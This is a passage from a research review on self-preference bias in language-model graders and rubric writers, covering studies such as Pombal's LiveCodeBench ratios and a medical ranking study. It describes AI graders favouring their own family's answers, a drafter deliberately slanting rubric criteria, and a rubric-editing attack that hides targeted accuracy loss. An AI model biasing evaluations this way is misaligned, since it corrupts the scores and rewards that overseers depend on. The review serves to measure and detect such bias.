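A drafter could bias a rubric in any of these ways without intending to, if it lists what it treats as good and its preferences match its family's habits. It could also do so deliberately, by choosing a criterion because it would help models in its family or hurt a rival. Both processes could produce the same rubric word for word, so even a large drafter effect is not evidence of intent.

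A researcher could look for intent by keeping the prompt fixed and changing only what the drafter is told about whose answers the rubric will score. Suppose a model from family A includes headings and caveats as criteria when it is told the rubric will compare A with B, but omits them when told it will compare two other families. Habit alone would not explain the change. Intent might, but a simpler explanation is also possible: mentioning family A might make the model more likely to list features typical of that family's answers. The evidence for intent would be stronger if the model wrote in its reasoning that it chose the criteria to favor its own family.

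Studies that measure only how a rubric changes scores cannot show why a model chose the criteria. The experiment by Yang and colleagues shows that models can write harmful criteria that look reasonable, but the researchers had instructed the model to do so. Chen and colleagues describe an attack in which small, natural-looking edits to a rubric cut accuracy in a subject chosen by the attackers by up to 27.9 per cent, while benchmark results held steady. Both cases show that deliberate bias could be hard to spot, but in neither did a model favour its own family on its own initiative.

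To deliberately favor its own model family, a drafter has to identify or infer which models' answers the rubric will score. Withholding that information would make deliberate favoritism harder, but it would do nothing about a drafter that prefers headings no matter which model wrote the answer.

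## Whether models favour their own family when quality is held fixed

A model that prefers its own answers to its rivals' may be biased, or its answers may be better. Suppose a grader prefers its own answer to a rival's on 70 of 100 questions. If its answer is better on those 70, it has graded well, but if its answer is better on only 50 of the 100, it has wrongly favoured itself at least 20 times. To tell these cases apart, researchers need a fair baseline to compare the 70 with, and they have spent much of the later research looking for one.

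### The early findings

Zheng and colleagues reported self-preference in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of language models as graders. Two papers from 2024 proposed causes. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that models better at recognising their own news summaries also favoured them more. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri found in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that graders gave higher marks to text they found easy to predict (text with low perplexity), whoever wrote it. A model usually finds its own text easy to predict, so it could favour that text without recognising it.

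These studies used tasks such as conversation and summarising. Chen, Wei and colleagues point out that such tasks have no objective standard for telling a better answer from one the model merely favours. When later researchers controlled for quality, the measured effect shrank, and for some models it disappeared or reversed.

### Comparing the grader with a known answer

Chen, Wei and colleagues used questions with checkable answers. Eleven graders from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The researchers looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was right, to separate justified from harmful self-preference. They calculated how many of a grader's votes for itself were correct, and how often it chose its own answer when that answer was wrong.

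For Qwen2.5-72B on mathematics, 97 per cent of the votes for itself were correct, but it also chose its own answer in 86 per cent of the cases where that answer was wrong. Both figures can be true because the model was rarely wrong. Suppose it is right in 93 of 100 pairs and wrong in seven, and chooses its own answer in 90 of the 93 and six of the seven. Then 90 of its 96 votes for itself are correct. The bias would hardly change its average score, but training on those seven questions would mostly reward wrong answers.

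This method needs an answer key. For open-ended tasks, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses "gold judgments", the majority verdict of a panel of three models from families outside the test. Its bias score is the share of comparisons a grader awards to its own answers minus the share the panel awards to the same answers. In comparisons with Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-72B awarded itself 52.3 per cent and the panel awarded it 54.5 per cent, so Qwen underrated itself. The Llama model awarded Qwen 50.0 per cent, so without the panel, the gap between the two models' verdicts would have looked like slight favouritism by one of them.

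The panel is an imperfect standard. In a check on 100 prompts, people preferred one model in 63 per cent of comparisons and the panel preferred it in 66 per cent, but the two agreed on only 74 per cent of individual prompts. With those totals, they would agree on about 54 per cent by chance. The score would also miss any preference that the panel shares with the grader.

Small models had by far the highest bias scores, with 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B against 2.1 for the 14B version. But a grader can get a high score by guessing. If the panel awards a weak model 5 per cent of its comparisons and the model picks winners at random, it will award itself about 50 per cent. Its bias score will be about 45 points even though it has no preference for its own work.

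### Separating favouritism from guesswork

Roytburg and colleagues deal with guessing through their baseline, in which another model's losing answer takes the place of the grader's own. For each question *x*, they calculate

$$\Delta(x)=P_x(\text{own beats rival})-P_x(\text{substitute beats rival})$$

Each *P<sub>x</sub>* is the probability that the grader votes for the first answer named over the second, and the substitute is a third model's answer. The rival's answer is the same in both comparisons. Roytburg and colleagues average the difference over the questions where the rival's answer is better than both others, and count the result as self-preference only if the average is statistically significantly above zero. A grader that guesses will vote for the two worse answers equally often and score zero.

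They reran four earlier studies this way, including those by Panickssery and colleagues and both Chen groups. Qwen2.5-0.5B had chosen its own inferior answers to open-ended prompts 49.8 per cent of the time, but its score after the subtraction was −0.2 points. GPT-4 had chosen its own inferior news summaries just under half the time, but its scores on the two sets of news articles fell to −18 and −23 points, meaning it was less likely to choose its own bad summary than another model's. This weakens the original evidence for self-recognition, which came from the same kind of task.

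Roytburg and colleagues conclude that only 10.4 per cent of the self-preference measured across 37,448 comparisons exceeds the baseline. In the abstract, they attach the other 89.6 per cent to the findings that remain significant, but in the body and conclusion they attribute it to the graders' uncertainty.

The self-preference that remains when quality is held fixed is concentrated in some of the larger models. On factual questions, it fell from 65 to 23 points for Llama-3.3-70B and from 62 to 19 for Qwen2.5-72B. Qwen2.5-72B also kept 20 points on mathematics, though that figure rests on only 20 usable errors. The mean reduction on mathematics, 98.8 per cent, hides such cases because it includes several models whose scores fell by more than 100 per cent, ending below zero. A developer using a large grader therefore cannot safely assume that nine-tenths of its apparent bias is harmless.

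The control depends on the two losing answers being equally plausible. If the substitute is more obviously wrong, the grader will choose it less often and appear to favour itself. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the grader, and got consistent but less precise results. Chen, Wei and colleagues had earlier reported that graders favoured their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned step by step before voting. Under the new baseline, this benefit was inconsistent, and Qwen models tended to favour themselves more.

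Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared answers of nearly equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated answers from twenty other models on a 10-point scale, and the researchers paired answers whose scores differed by at most 0.25. The twenty models then acted as graders. The researchers measured each model's bias as how often it chose its own answer in both presentation orders, minus how often it chose a given answer when neither was its own. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74 per cent of the time against a baseline of 43 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19 per cent of the time against a baseline of 42 per cent. Seven of the twenty did not meet the study's standard for telling clearly good answers from clearly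 bad ones, so their results are weak evidence.

LongCat could be choosing its own answers often because they are written in a style that most graders favour, rather than because they are its own. To rule this out, a researcher has to have other graders judge the same answers.

### Holding the answer fixed and changing the grader

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues at Stanford tested this in medicine in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*. They took 620 clinical questions across 30 specialties that practising US physicians had submitted to the OpenEvidence platform. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family, answered every question. Each model then graded all eight answers to each question, which were shown in random order without the names of the models that wrote them. It scored each answer on five criteria and ranked the answers from 1 (best) to 8. This produced 4,960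 rankings in total.

The bias of model *m* on question *q*, in places, is

$$B_m(q)=\frac{1}{7}\sum_{g\neq m}R_g(m,q)-R_m(m,q)$$

where *R<sub>g</sub>*(*m*, *q*) is the rank that grader *g* gives to model *m*'s answer. The first part is the average rank from the seven outside graders, and the second is the rank from the model's own grader. If the outsiders rank an answer 4.2 on average and its own model ranks it third, the bias is 1.2 places. Every rank in the formula refers to the same answer, so a model cannot appear biased just because it writes well.

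On average, graders ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than outside graders ranked those same answers (95 per cent confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). All eight graders favoured their own answers, but by very different amounts.

| Model | Average rank from all eight graders | Bias towards its own answers, in places | Rival answers it ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 2.94 | 89.5% |
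| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 2.22 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | 1.24 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | 0.73 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | 0.68 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | 0.65 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 0.32 | 18.8% |

The last column shows why simple win rates mislead. The Qwen models ranked their own answers higher than outsiders did, but win rates hide this because the models still usually ranked those answers below their rivals'. Opus's 0.97 in the bias column could understate its preference. The published averages imply that outsiders already ranked its answers about second, so Opus could move them up by only about one place, and it nearly always did.

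Scores out of 5 and ranks gave different results. Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than outside graders did, yet ranked them above 94 per cent of competing answers. The study relies mainly on ranks because a strict grader can give its own work low scores and still score everyone else's lower.

Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study does not establish which grader was right about any particular answer. But the graders cannot all be right about their own answers, because the places in any ranking of eight average 4.5, and these graders placed their own answers at about 3.4 on average.

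Random ranking does not explain the largest bias, Sol's 2.94, either. A grader that ranked at random would place its own answer at 4.5 on average. Outsiders placed Sol's answers at about 4.7, so random ranking would have given Sol a bias of only about 0.2. This explanation is more plausible for the Qwen results, because outsiders ranked those answers near the bottom and careless grading would move them towards the middle.

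The average bias was positive in every specialty. It was smaller in a second experiment, in which the eight models played the doctor in 200 simulated consultations and then ranked the conversations. The bias in that experiment ranged from 0.53 to 0.62 places, with no clear trend as graders saw more of the conversation.

### From one model to its family

Graders favoured their own family's answers by 1.27 places (95 per cent interval 1.23 to 1.31). The paper cautions that this figure includes each model's ranking of its own answer, so it does not show whether a model also favours its sibling. It says that properly separating self-preference from preference for a sibling would take more models per family and repeated answers from each.

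The published averages allow a rough check on whether graders favour their siblings' answers. If they did not, averaging the two graders in each family would have roughly halved the bias, to about 0.6 places. Assuming that 1.27 is a plain average over both graders and both answers, the two results imply a bias of about 1.4 places towards a model's own answers and 1.2 towards its sibling's, both relative to graders from other families. On these figures, replacing a grader with its sibling would remove little of the bias.

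Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested family preference without letting any grader score its own output. Graders from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts, judging each pair in both orders. A grader's score for a family is the average result of that family's comparisons, where a win counts as 1, a loss as 0, and a tie or a verdict that changes with the order as 0.5.

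Awuni and colleagues also show that comparing a grader's support for its own family with its support for the others can hide or exaggerate bias, because some families write better answers. On this measure, Qwen looked heavily biased, at 16 percentage points, and Yi looked neutral, but Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest. When the answers stay the same and only the grader changes, both families gain 7.6 points from their own grader. Qwen's answers scored 0.620 with the Qwen grader and 0.544 with the other three, while Yi's scored 0.497 with the Yi grader and 0.421 with the others. The gain across all four families averaged 6.7 points, ranging from 3.4 for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

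Two annotators provided an independent check on quality. On 248 comparisons where they agreed, adding their verdict to the statistical model barely changed the family effect. Guessing could still explain Yi's result, because a grader that often reverses itself will score every family near 0.5, which would raise a weak family's score. It cannot explain Qwen's result, because guessing would have lowered Qwen's score towards 0.5.

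Other studies found smaller or less consistent effects. *Play Favorites* reported self-preference in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost none in weaker Claude models, and no family preference in Llama or Mistral. In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, Claude, Gemini and GPT graders were modestly less likely to call an answer unacceptable when it came from their own family, after adjusting for each grader's strictness and each model's failure rate.

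*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) detected no extra preference for a model's own text in its data, and describes the wider evidence as showing a small, uneven effect due largely to style. It also cites a study by Guey and Bougault that used a program to check answers and found no self-preference in four model families. However, that study could have missed an effect of up to 13 points, including one the size of that in *Who Judges Matters*.

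### Why graders favour familiar answers

Models are poor at recognising their own writing when asked directly, although self-recognition is the most intuitive cause of self-preference. Most models tested in *Know Thyself?* (2025) rarely said that they had written a text, and scored below the study's 90 per cent baseline. A model might still react to its own writing without being able to identify it. According to *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), models are more certain about what comes next when reading their own text than when reading another model's, even if both models are writing as pirates. Familiarity would also produce this result, so it does not show that recognition causes the preference.

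Telling a grader who wrote something can by itself change the score. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models choose ingredients for a story and then grade the choices on a seven-point scale. Graders scored the same choices 0.43 points higher when they were labelled "your own selection" than when they were labelled "another language model", whoever had made them. But the medical graders favoured their own answers without labels, and did so slightly less when they saw the models' names, so beliefs about authorship cannot be the main cause of their preference.

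Familiarity has stronger support. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to each grader. On average, graders gave words in their own family's answers about twice the probability they gave words in other families' answers. Controlling for predictability reduced the family effect by 61 per cent. The researchers caution that this does not establish a cause, because something else could make an answer both easier to predict and better in the grader's view. A direct test of familiarity would vary an answer's predictability while keeping its quality the same.

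Style is part of what makes text familiar. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same lively style, Llama-3.1-8B's bias score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Some bias remained, which suggests that content matters too. But rewriting an answer also changes how predictable it is, so the experiment does not separate the effect of style from that of familiarity. In *Who Judges Matters*, a general measure of similarity did not predict graders' choices, but the measure did not capture specific habits such as lists, headings and hedging.

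Models in the same family may also share standards for what makes an answer good. For example, training can teach a model both to include warnings and to rate answers with warnings more highly. It would then favour answers from its own family without recognising their source or preferring their phrasing. Chen, Wang and colleagues found indirect support for this by training a Llama and a Qwen model on the same conversations. The two had bias scores of 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the developers' own versions, which were trained on different data. The shared training could have made the models' standards more alike, but it could equally have made their writing more alike.

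### Which causes could affect a drafter

Self-recognition has the least scope when a model writes criteria, because a model that sees only the question has no answer to recognise. If it also sees sample answers or a reference answer, it could react to text from related models, either because it recognises the text or because the text is familiar. Familiarity might also matter without samples, because a model tends to write what it finds probable. If it imagines a good answer before listing criteria, that answer will probably resemble the ones it writes itself. Style can affect the rubric when a model turns one of its habits, such as using headings, into a criterion.

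Shared ideas of quality are the most direct way a model's criteria could favour its own family, because the model can apply them without seeing any answers. None of these experiments tested this with models that write criteria.

The story experiment by Chae and colleagues is the closest to a test of criteria writing, because choosing story ingredients resembles choosing criteria. Each model picked 20 items from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, so the choices contained none of its own prose. A simple classifier could still identify the model from its choices 51 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent by chance. But graders that saw no labels did not favour their own choices after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the choices and each grader's strictness, and removed two graders that gave nearly everything the same marks.

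If criteria work like story ingredients, models will write recognisably different rubrics without necessarily preferring their own. Such a rubric could still favour answers from the family of the model that wrote it, but the experiment did not test this because it included no answers to score.

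## Whether a rubric stops a grader favouring its own family

A rubric could limit favouritism by leaving the grader less to decide. Style and familiarity can sway a grader that chooses the better of two answers, but they should have little effect on one that only checks whether an answer contains a comma. Pombal and colleagues ran the most thorough test of this idea.

### Criteria that a program can check

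Twelve models from the GPT, Claude, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families wrote and graded the answers. Each grader saw one answer and one criterion at a time and replied yes or no. For two of the three benchmarks, a program supplied the correct verdicts. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas", and each instruction became a criterion. LiveCodeBench has programming problems with hidden tests. Each of 5,685 tests became a criterion, so the grader had to judge whether a program would pass it.

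Pombal and colleagues measure favouritism as a ratio:

$$R(g)=\frac{F(g,g)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m}F(g,m)}$$

*F*(*g*, *m*) is the share of model *m*'s failed criteria that grader *g* wrongly passes, and the sum runs over the *n* models outside the grader's family. A grader that wrongly passes 30 per cent of its own failed criteria and 20 per cent of unrelated models' has a ratio of 1.5. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment. To measure family preference, the researchers replace the numerator with the average *F* for the other models in the grader's family.

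| Grader | IFEval, own answers | LiveCodeBench, own answers | LiveCodeBench, siblings' answers | HealthBench, own answers | HealthBench, siblings' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 11.91 | 1.54 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 8.95 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 1.62 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 | 1.71 | 1.70 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.18 | 1.12 | 1.06 |
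| Qwen 3 30B | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.15 | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 1.06 | 2.21 | 1.41 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 1.20 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.03 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 | 1.54 | 1.27 | 1.16 | 1.22 |

GPT-5's ratio of 20.15 on LiveCodeBench is far above the median of about 1.4. Eight of the twelve graders there have 95 per cent intervals entirely above 1. Favour towards siblings is more widespread, with eleven intervals above 1. On IFEval, eleven graders have ratios above 1, but the median is 1.07 and the result is statistically significant for only two.

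GPT-5's ratio is convincing on LiveCodeBench but not on IFEval. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of its own 337 failed tests, or 38 per cent, compared with an average of 1.9 per cent for unrelated models. On IFEval, it wrongly passed 7 of its own 32 failures, or 22 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for unrelated models. The IFEval ratio is therefore 1.47, but its interval runs from 0.48 to 2.53, and two fewer mistakes would have lowered it to about 1.05.

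A high ratio can have a small effect on scores if the model fails few tests. GPT-5 failed only 6 per cent of the LiveCodeBench tests, so its extra leniency towards itself added about 2 percentage points to its pass rate. Llama 4 Scout's ratio was 1.17, but it failed half the tests. It wrongly passed 79 per cent of those failures, against 68 per cent for unrelated models, which added about 6 points to its pass rate.

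A grader that wrongly passes most failures also cannot reach a high ratio. On IFEval, Gemma 3 4B wrongly passed 96 per cent of unrelated models' failures, so its ratio could not have exceeded 1.04 even if it had passed every failure of its own. Its actual ratio of 1.03 is therefore poor evidence of fairness. A grader's ratio can rise as its accuracy improves. When Pombal and colleagues set Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning effort explicitly instead of using the default, its accuracy on IFEval rose from 84 to 92 per cent and its ratio from 0.98 to about 1.6.

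### Failures that are hard to spot

GPT-5 was also the best of the twelve models at programming, so its failed programs may contain subtler errors than those of other models. GPT-OSS-120B was even more lenient with GPT-5's failures than with its own, which could be due to family preference or to GPT-5's errors being hard to see.

To separate the two explanations, Pombal and colleagues grouped answers by how many of the twelve graders judged them correctly, then recalculated the ratio within each group. If subtle errors fully explained GPT-5's ratio, it would fall to about 1 among answers that were equally hard to grade. In the main analysis, it was 13.7 and 14.7 in the two hardest groups, 7.4 in the next, and zero in the easiest, where GPT-5 wrongly passed none of its own failures.

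The result for GPT-OSS-120B is weaker. Its ratio fell from 5.97 to 1.1 in the hardest group and 2.0 in the next, and the intervals for both lower ratios include 1. GPT-OSS-120B therefore only partly fits Pombal and colleagues' description of high ratios persisting in every strong model except Qwen 3 235B.

A second control, similar to that of Roytburg and colleagues, used only tests that both GPT-5 and one rival had failed. GPT-5's ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 209 shared failures, and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B, on 247. These figures measure GPT-5's favouritism better than the headline ratio of 20, which also reflects how obvious the weaker models' failures were. One program can still fail a test more obviously than another, but that would have to explain a fivefold difference.

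The study also examined which features of the answers were associated with favouritism. Nine open-weight graders guessed whether they had written each program. Their combined ratio on LiveCodeBench was 1.88 for programs they recognised as their own and 0.72 for those they did not. Predictability explained less of the favouritism. The ratio was still 1.48 among the quarter of programs most predictable to the graders, so familiar wording cannot be the whole cause. Across all twelve graders, the ratio rose from 0.90 for their shortest programs to 5.32 for their longest. Long programs are harder to check, which gives a grader more opportunity to accept its own work as correct.

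### Medical criteria without an answer key

HealthBench is closer to the work for which developers use rubrics. Physicians wrote its criteria for 5,000 medical conversations, and many of the criteria call for judgement about tone, context or urgency. Any favouritism in the scores therefore arose when models applied the criteria, and the experiment cannot show what would happen if a GPT or Gemma model wrote them.

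No complete set of correct verdicts exists for these criteria. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) explains that HealthBench's file of physician verdicts covers only 34 general criteria that many conversations share. Pombal and colleagues therefore used the majority vote of five graders, one from each family, as the reference.

Against that vote, six graders had ratios clearly above 1, four clearly below 1 and two close to 1. Both Llama models were among the four below 1. Llama 4 Maverick wrongly passed 17 per cent of its own failures and 24 per cent of unrelated models' failures. Its ratio stayed at 0.71 when the researchers compared it only with models of similar quality, so its poor answers alone do not explain the low ratio.

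For some other graders, the direction of the result depended on which models were included in the comparison. When it was limited to models of similar quality, Claude Haiku 4.5's ratio rose from 0.90 to 1.13, while Qwen 3 235B's fell from 1.12 to 0.95. A ratio within about 0.2 of 1 on HealthBench is therefore weak evidence either way. GPT-5's ratio fell only from 1.54 to 1.38.

Pombal and colleagues also calculated how far each grader moved each model's overall score from the reference. They subtracted the grader's average difference across all twelve models so that general leniency would not count as favouritism. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5 raised its own score by 4.6 points. Gemma 3 4B raised its own by 10.9 points and those of the other two models in its family by 8.5 and 5.8.

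Something about the Gemma answers seems to have earned them the extra credit. Poor grading could produce part of such a shift, because it pulls all scores towards the middle and so helps weak models such as Gemma 3 4B. But Gemma 3 4B raised the scores of the two Llama models, which were weaker still, by only 1.6 and 0.5 points, and lowered the score of Claude Haiku 4.5, a model of similar quality, by 5.

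GPT-5 wrongly passed failures by its sibling, GPT-OSS-120B, 1.37 times as often as failures by unrelated models, yet it lowered GPT-OSS-120B's overall score by 1.5 points. The ratio counts only undeserved passes, while the score also reflects deserved credit that GPT-5 withheld. A reward computed from the whole rubric would reflect both kinds of error.

### Why the majority vote is a weak reference

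A panel used to measure a grader's favouritism will tend to hide it if the panel includes the grader or another model from its family. Pombal and colleagues name GPT-OSS-120B as their panel's GPT member, although their table of quality checks lists GPT-5. When they excluded each grader's family from the vote, GPT-OSS-120B's ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26 and GPT-5's from 1.54 to 1.67. The Llama ratios hardly changed.

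A majority of graders can also make the same mistake. On LiveCodeBench tests that every program had failed, the largest grader from each family agreed with the others more often than chance would predict. Since the correct verdict was always "fail", they must have shared some mistakes. On HealthBench, a mistake shared by the majority would be counted as the correct verdict, and a grader that judged the criterion correctly could appear biased. This might explain part of GPT-5's 4.6 points, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored GPT-5 higher than the panel did, by 1.9 points.

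Subtracting a grader's average leniency does not correct for strictness that varies between kinds of criteria. *MeditronFO* (2026) found that one Gemma grader was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for particular HealthBench conversations but stricter on the 34 general ones. If two models do well on different kinds of criteria, such a grader could help one of them without favouring answers because of which model wrote them. The HealthBench shifts are large enough to change a close ranking, but the evidence for them is weaker than for the LiveCodeBench results.

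### Which criteria are most exposed

To see where self-preference was strongest, Pombal and colleagues fitted a statistical model to about 212,000 verdicts from 400 HealthBench conversations. It estimates how much each type of criterion adds to a grader's odds of giving undeserved credit specifically when grading its own answer.

Criteria labelled with the communication theme had the largest estimate, a 6.5-fold increase in the odds, but the interval runs from 1.1 to 38. The estimates for emergency referrals and global health were both about 2, with intervals from just above 1 to about 4. These topics are probably more exposed, but the intervals are too wide to show precisely how much. Criteria that HealthBench classes as measuring communication quality showed no extra self-preference, so the communication result applies to the topic label and not to clear writing in general.

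The effect on negative criteria, which describe errors, was small but more precisely estimated. A grader gives undeserved credit on these criteria by overlooking the error, and the odds of that rose by an extra 8 per cent when the answer was its own. A grader that would otherwise overlook 20 per cent of such errors would overlook about 21 per cent in its own answers. This increase is too small to justify dropping negative criteria about dangerous advice from a rubric.

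Disagreement among graders may be a more practical warning sign. On IFEval, self-preference fell when the researchers removed criteria on which graders often disagreed. But this filter would keep any criterion that all the graders get wrong in the same way, and it could remove one that is hard to judge but important to the patient.

### Separate criteria, one score or a choice between two

Pombal and colleagues also tested whether the grading format matters. On IFEval, the open-weight models graded one criterion at a time, graded all the criteria in one reply, gave a single direct score, or chose between two answers. Self-preference was much stronger in pairwise comparison than in the other formats. Direct scoring produced about as much self-preference as grading one criterion at a time, which produced slightly more than grading all the criteria together.

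The graders saw the same criteria in every format, and even the direct score was a grader's count of how many criteria the answer met. The experiment shows that placing two answers side by side makes favouritism worse, but it does not show that a rubric reduces it. The researchers suggest that graders identify their own answer more easily when they see a rival's beside it. They did not test GPT-5 or the Claude models in the other formats because of the cost, so the result may not hold for the graders with some of the highest ratios on LiveCodeBench.

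### A study that found no self-preference

Lin's August 2026 exam study is more reassuring, since neither GPT nor Claude graders showed signs of favouring their own family. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered 24 open-ended questions at three levels of reasoning effort, and the same six configurations then graded every answer three times.

The graders gave a blank answer sheet zero every time and gave a sheet of official answers 99 per cent on average. No human examiner marked the models' answers, so it is unclear how well the graders judged answers between these extremes.

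The main experiment had only one model per family, a limitation that Lin acknowledges, so it could not detect whether a grader favoured other models from its own family. A GPT model that graded its own answers fairly could still favour another GPT model's.

Lin's study would have had difficulty detecting the kind of favouritism that Pombal and colleagues measured, because answers earned about 87 per cent of the marks on average and a biased grader could restore only the other 13 per cent. If a grader wrongly restored an extra tenth of its own family's lost marks, the family's score would rise by 1.3 points. That would be hard to detect with 24 questions, and Lin gives no confidence interval for the family comparison. GPT-5's twentyfold ratio on LiveCodeBench corresponded to a change of only about 2 points in its own pass rate, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

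It is also unclear whether the rubric is what kept the graders from favouring their own family. When Lin removed both the official answer and the detailed criteria from twelve of the questions, the graders' agreement fell from about 0.88 to 0.63, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and marks rose by 7 percentage points. But Lin reports no comparison between families without the full rubric, so these graders might not have favoured their own family even without it.

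### A medical test with and without criteria

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* compared grading with and without criteria, which the exam study did not do. With five criteria to consider, its eight graders ranked their own medical answers 1.22 places higher than outside graders did. When they ranked the same answers again without criteria, on a random 100 of the 620 questions, the bias was 1.26 places (interval 1.16 to 1.36), and seven of the eight still clearly favoured themselves.

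The paper's conclusion that rubric design is not an effective way to control self-preference goes too far, because the rubric tested was weak. Its five criteria were broad qualities such as accuracy, clinical utility and completeness, each scored from 0 to 5, and the graders did not have to follow those scores when they ranked the answers. A criterion such as "recommends a first dose of about 150 mEq" would leave much less to the grader's judgement. The test does show that naming general qualities does little to control self-preference, which is useful to know because models often draft criteria of that kind.

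### What might explain the conflict

The most obvious difference is that most of the exam questions came with an official answer, while the LiveCodeBench and medical graders had to judge answers without one.

A reference answer doesn't always remove the bias, though. Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Composition, Not Conversation*, had eleven open-weight models answer questions about images and grade all the answers against human-written reference answers. After the researchers adjusted for each model's ability and each grader's leniency, every model still favoured itself, by an average of 2.6 points. Without the smallest model, which favoured itself by 12.9 points, the average was about 1.6. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) also found self-preference in image-judging models with and without reference answers, although supplying one significantly changed the size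 of the bias in most cases.

Shared definitions of a correct answer do not remove self-preference either. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) describes a German medical benchmark in which models graded answers using the same labels and medical criteria as a panel of physicians. Four of the five models that graded their own answers rated them more favourably than graders from other families did. Five of six comparisons between models from the same family also showed favouritism.

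*ProfBench* suggests that certain graders from other families share some of a model's apparent self-preference. Experts wrote its criteria and also decided whether answers by OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek's R1 met them, so Wang and colleagues could measure each grader's errors against human verdicts. At medium reasoning effort, o3 overcredited its own answers by 3.0 percentage points, about 1.9 more than its average error on the other two models' answers. A Qwen grader, a Kimi grader and a DeepSeek grader also leaned towards o3's answers, by 1.9 to 2.1 points. But Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning treated the three models' answers almost alike, and Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning leaned against o3's answers by 1.8 points. Whether replacing o3 with an outside grader would have helped therefore depends on which grader replaced it.

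The grading format and the choice of models probably matter too. The medical graders ranked eight answers side by side, which may encourage favouritism as pairwise comparison does, while the exam graders marked one answer sheet at a time against the criteria. The most biased medical grader, GPT-5.6 Sol, also graded the exam answers in a supplementary check, but Lin did not report how it treated each family.

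A fairer test of rubrics would keep the graders and answers fixed, change the guidance from general headings to specific criteria to an official answer, and report the family gap at each step. Lin has published the individual grading reports from the exam study, so other researchers could calculate that gap with the full rubric, with the official answer alone and with neither. But the reduced conditions include only twelve questions, so they could detect only a large effect.

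## Whether the author of a rubric changes who wins

The experiments on grading kept each rubric fixed and changed the model that applied it. To measure the drafter effect, a study would instead change only the model that wrote the rubric. A complete study would test every combination of model families as drafter, grader and answerer. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have done this. The closest evidence comes from studies that changed the drafter but measured something else, and from studies in which models wrote test questions instead of criteria.

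### Experiments that change the drafter

*GenRubric* scored the same eight models' answers under rubrics from several drafters. One grader, Qwen3.5-27B, applied every rubric, so the differences in ranking come from the rubrics. On a scale where 1 means the same order as under the experts' rubric and 0 means no relation, GPT-5.2's rubrics averaged 0.43, Claude Sonnet 4.6's 0.41 and DeepSeek-V3.2's 0.28. Thoroughness may explain part of the difference, since GPT-5.2's rubrics were more than twice as long as DeepSeek's. A test of self-preference would also need to compare how GPT-5.2's answers ranked under its own rubrics and under DeepSeek's, which agreement with experts doesn't measure.

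In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) also changed only the model that wrote the rubrics. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B wrote rubrics for 105 HealthBench conversations. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote the answers and Gemini 3.8 Flash graded them. The researchers then had Terra edit each answer just enough to meet every criterion in a drafted rubric, and counted how many more of the physicians' criteria the edited answer met than the original had.

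Answers edited to satisfy Opus's rubrics met 11 per cent of the physicians' criteria they had previously failed. With the DeepSeek and Qwen rubrics, the gain was not clearly above zero. Who writes a rubric can therefore affect how much an answer improves when a model edits it to satisfy that rubric. This is little evidence about family preference, because none of the three drafters was related to the model that wrote the answers. Opus was also the only leading proprietary model among the drafters, so its rubrics could have helped more because it is more capable.

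### Models that write their own tests

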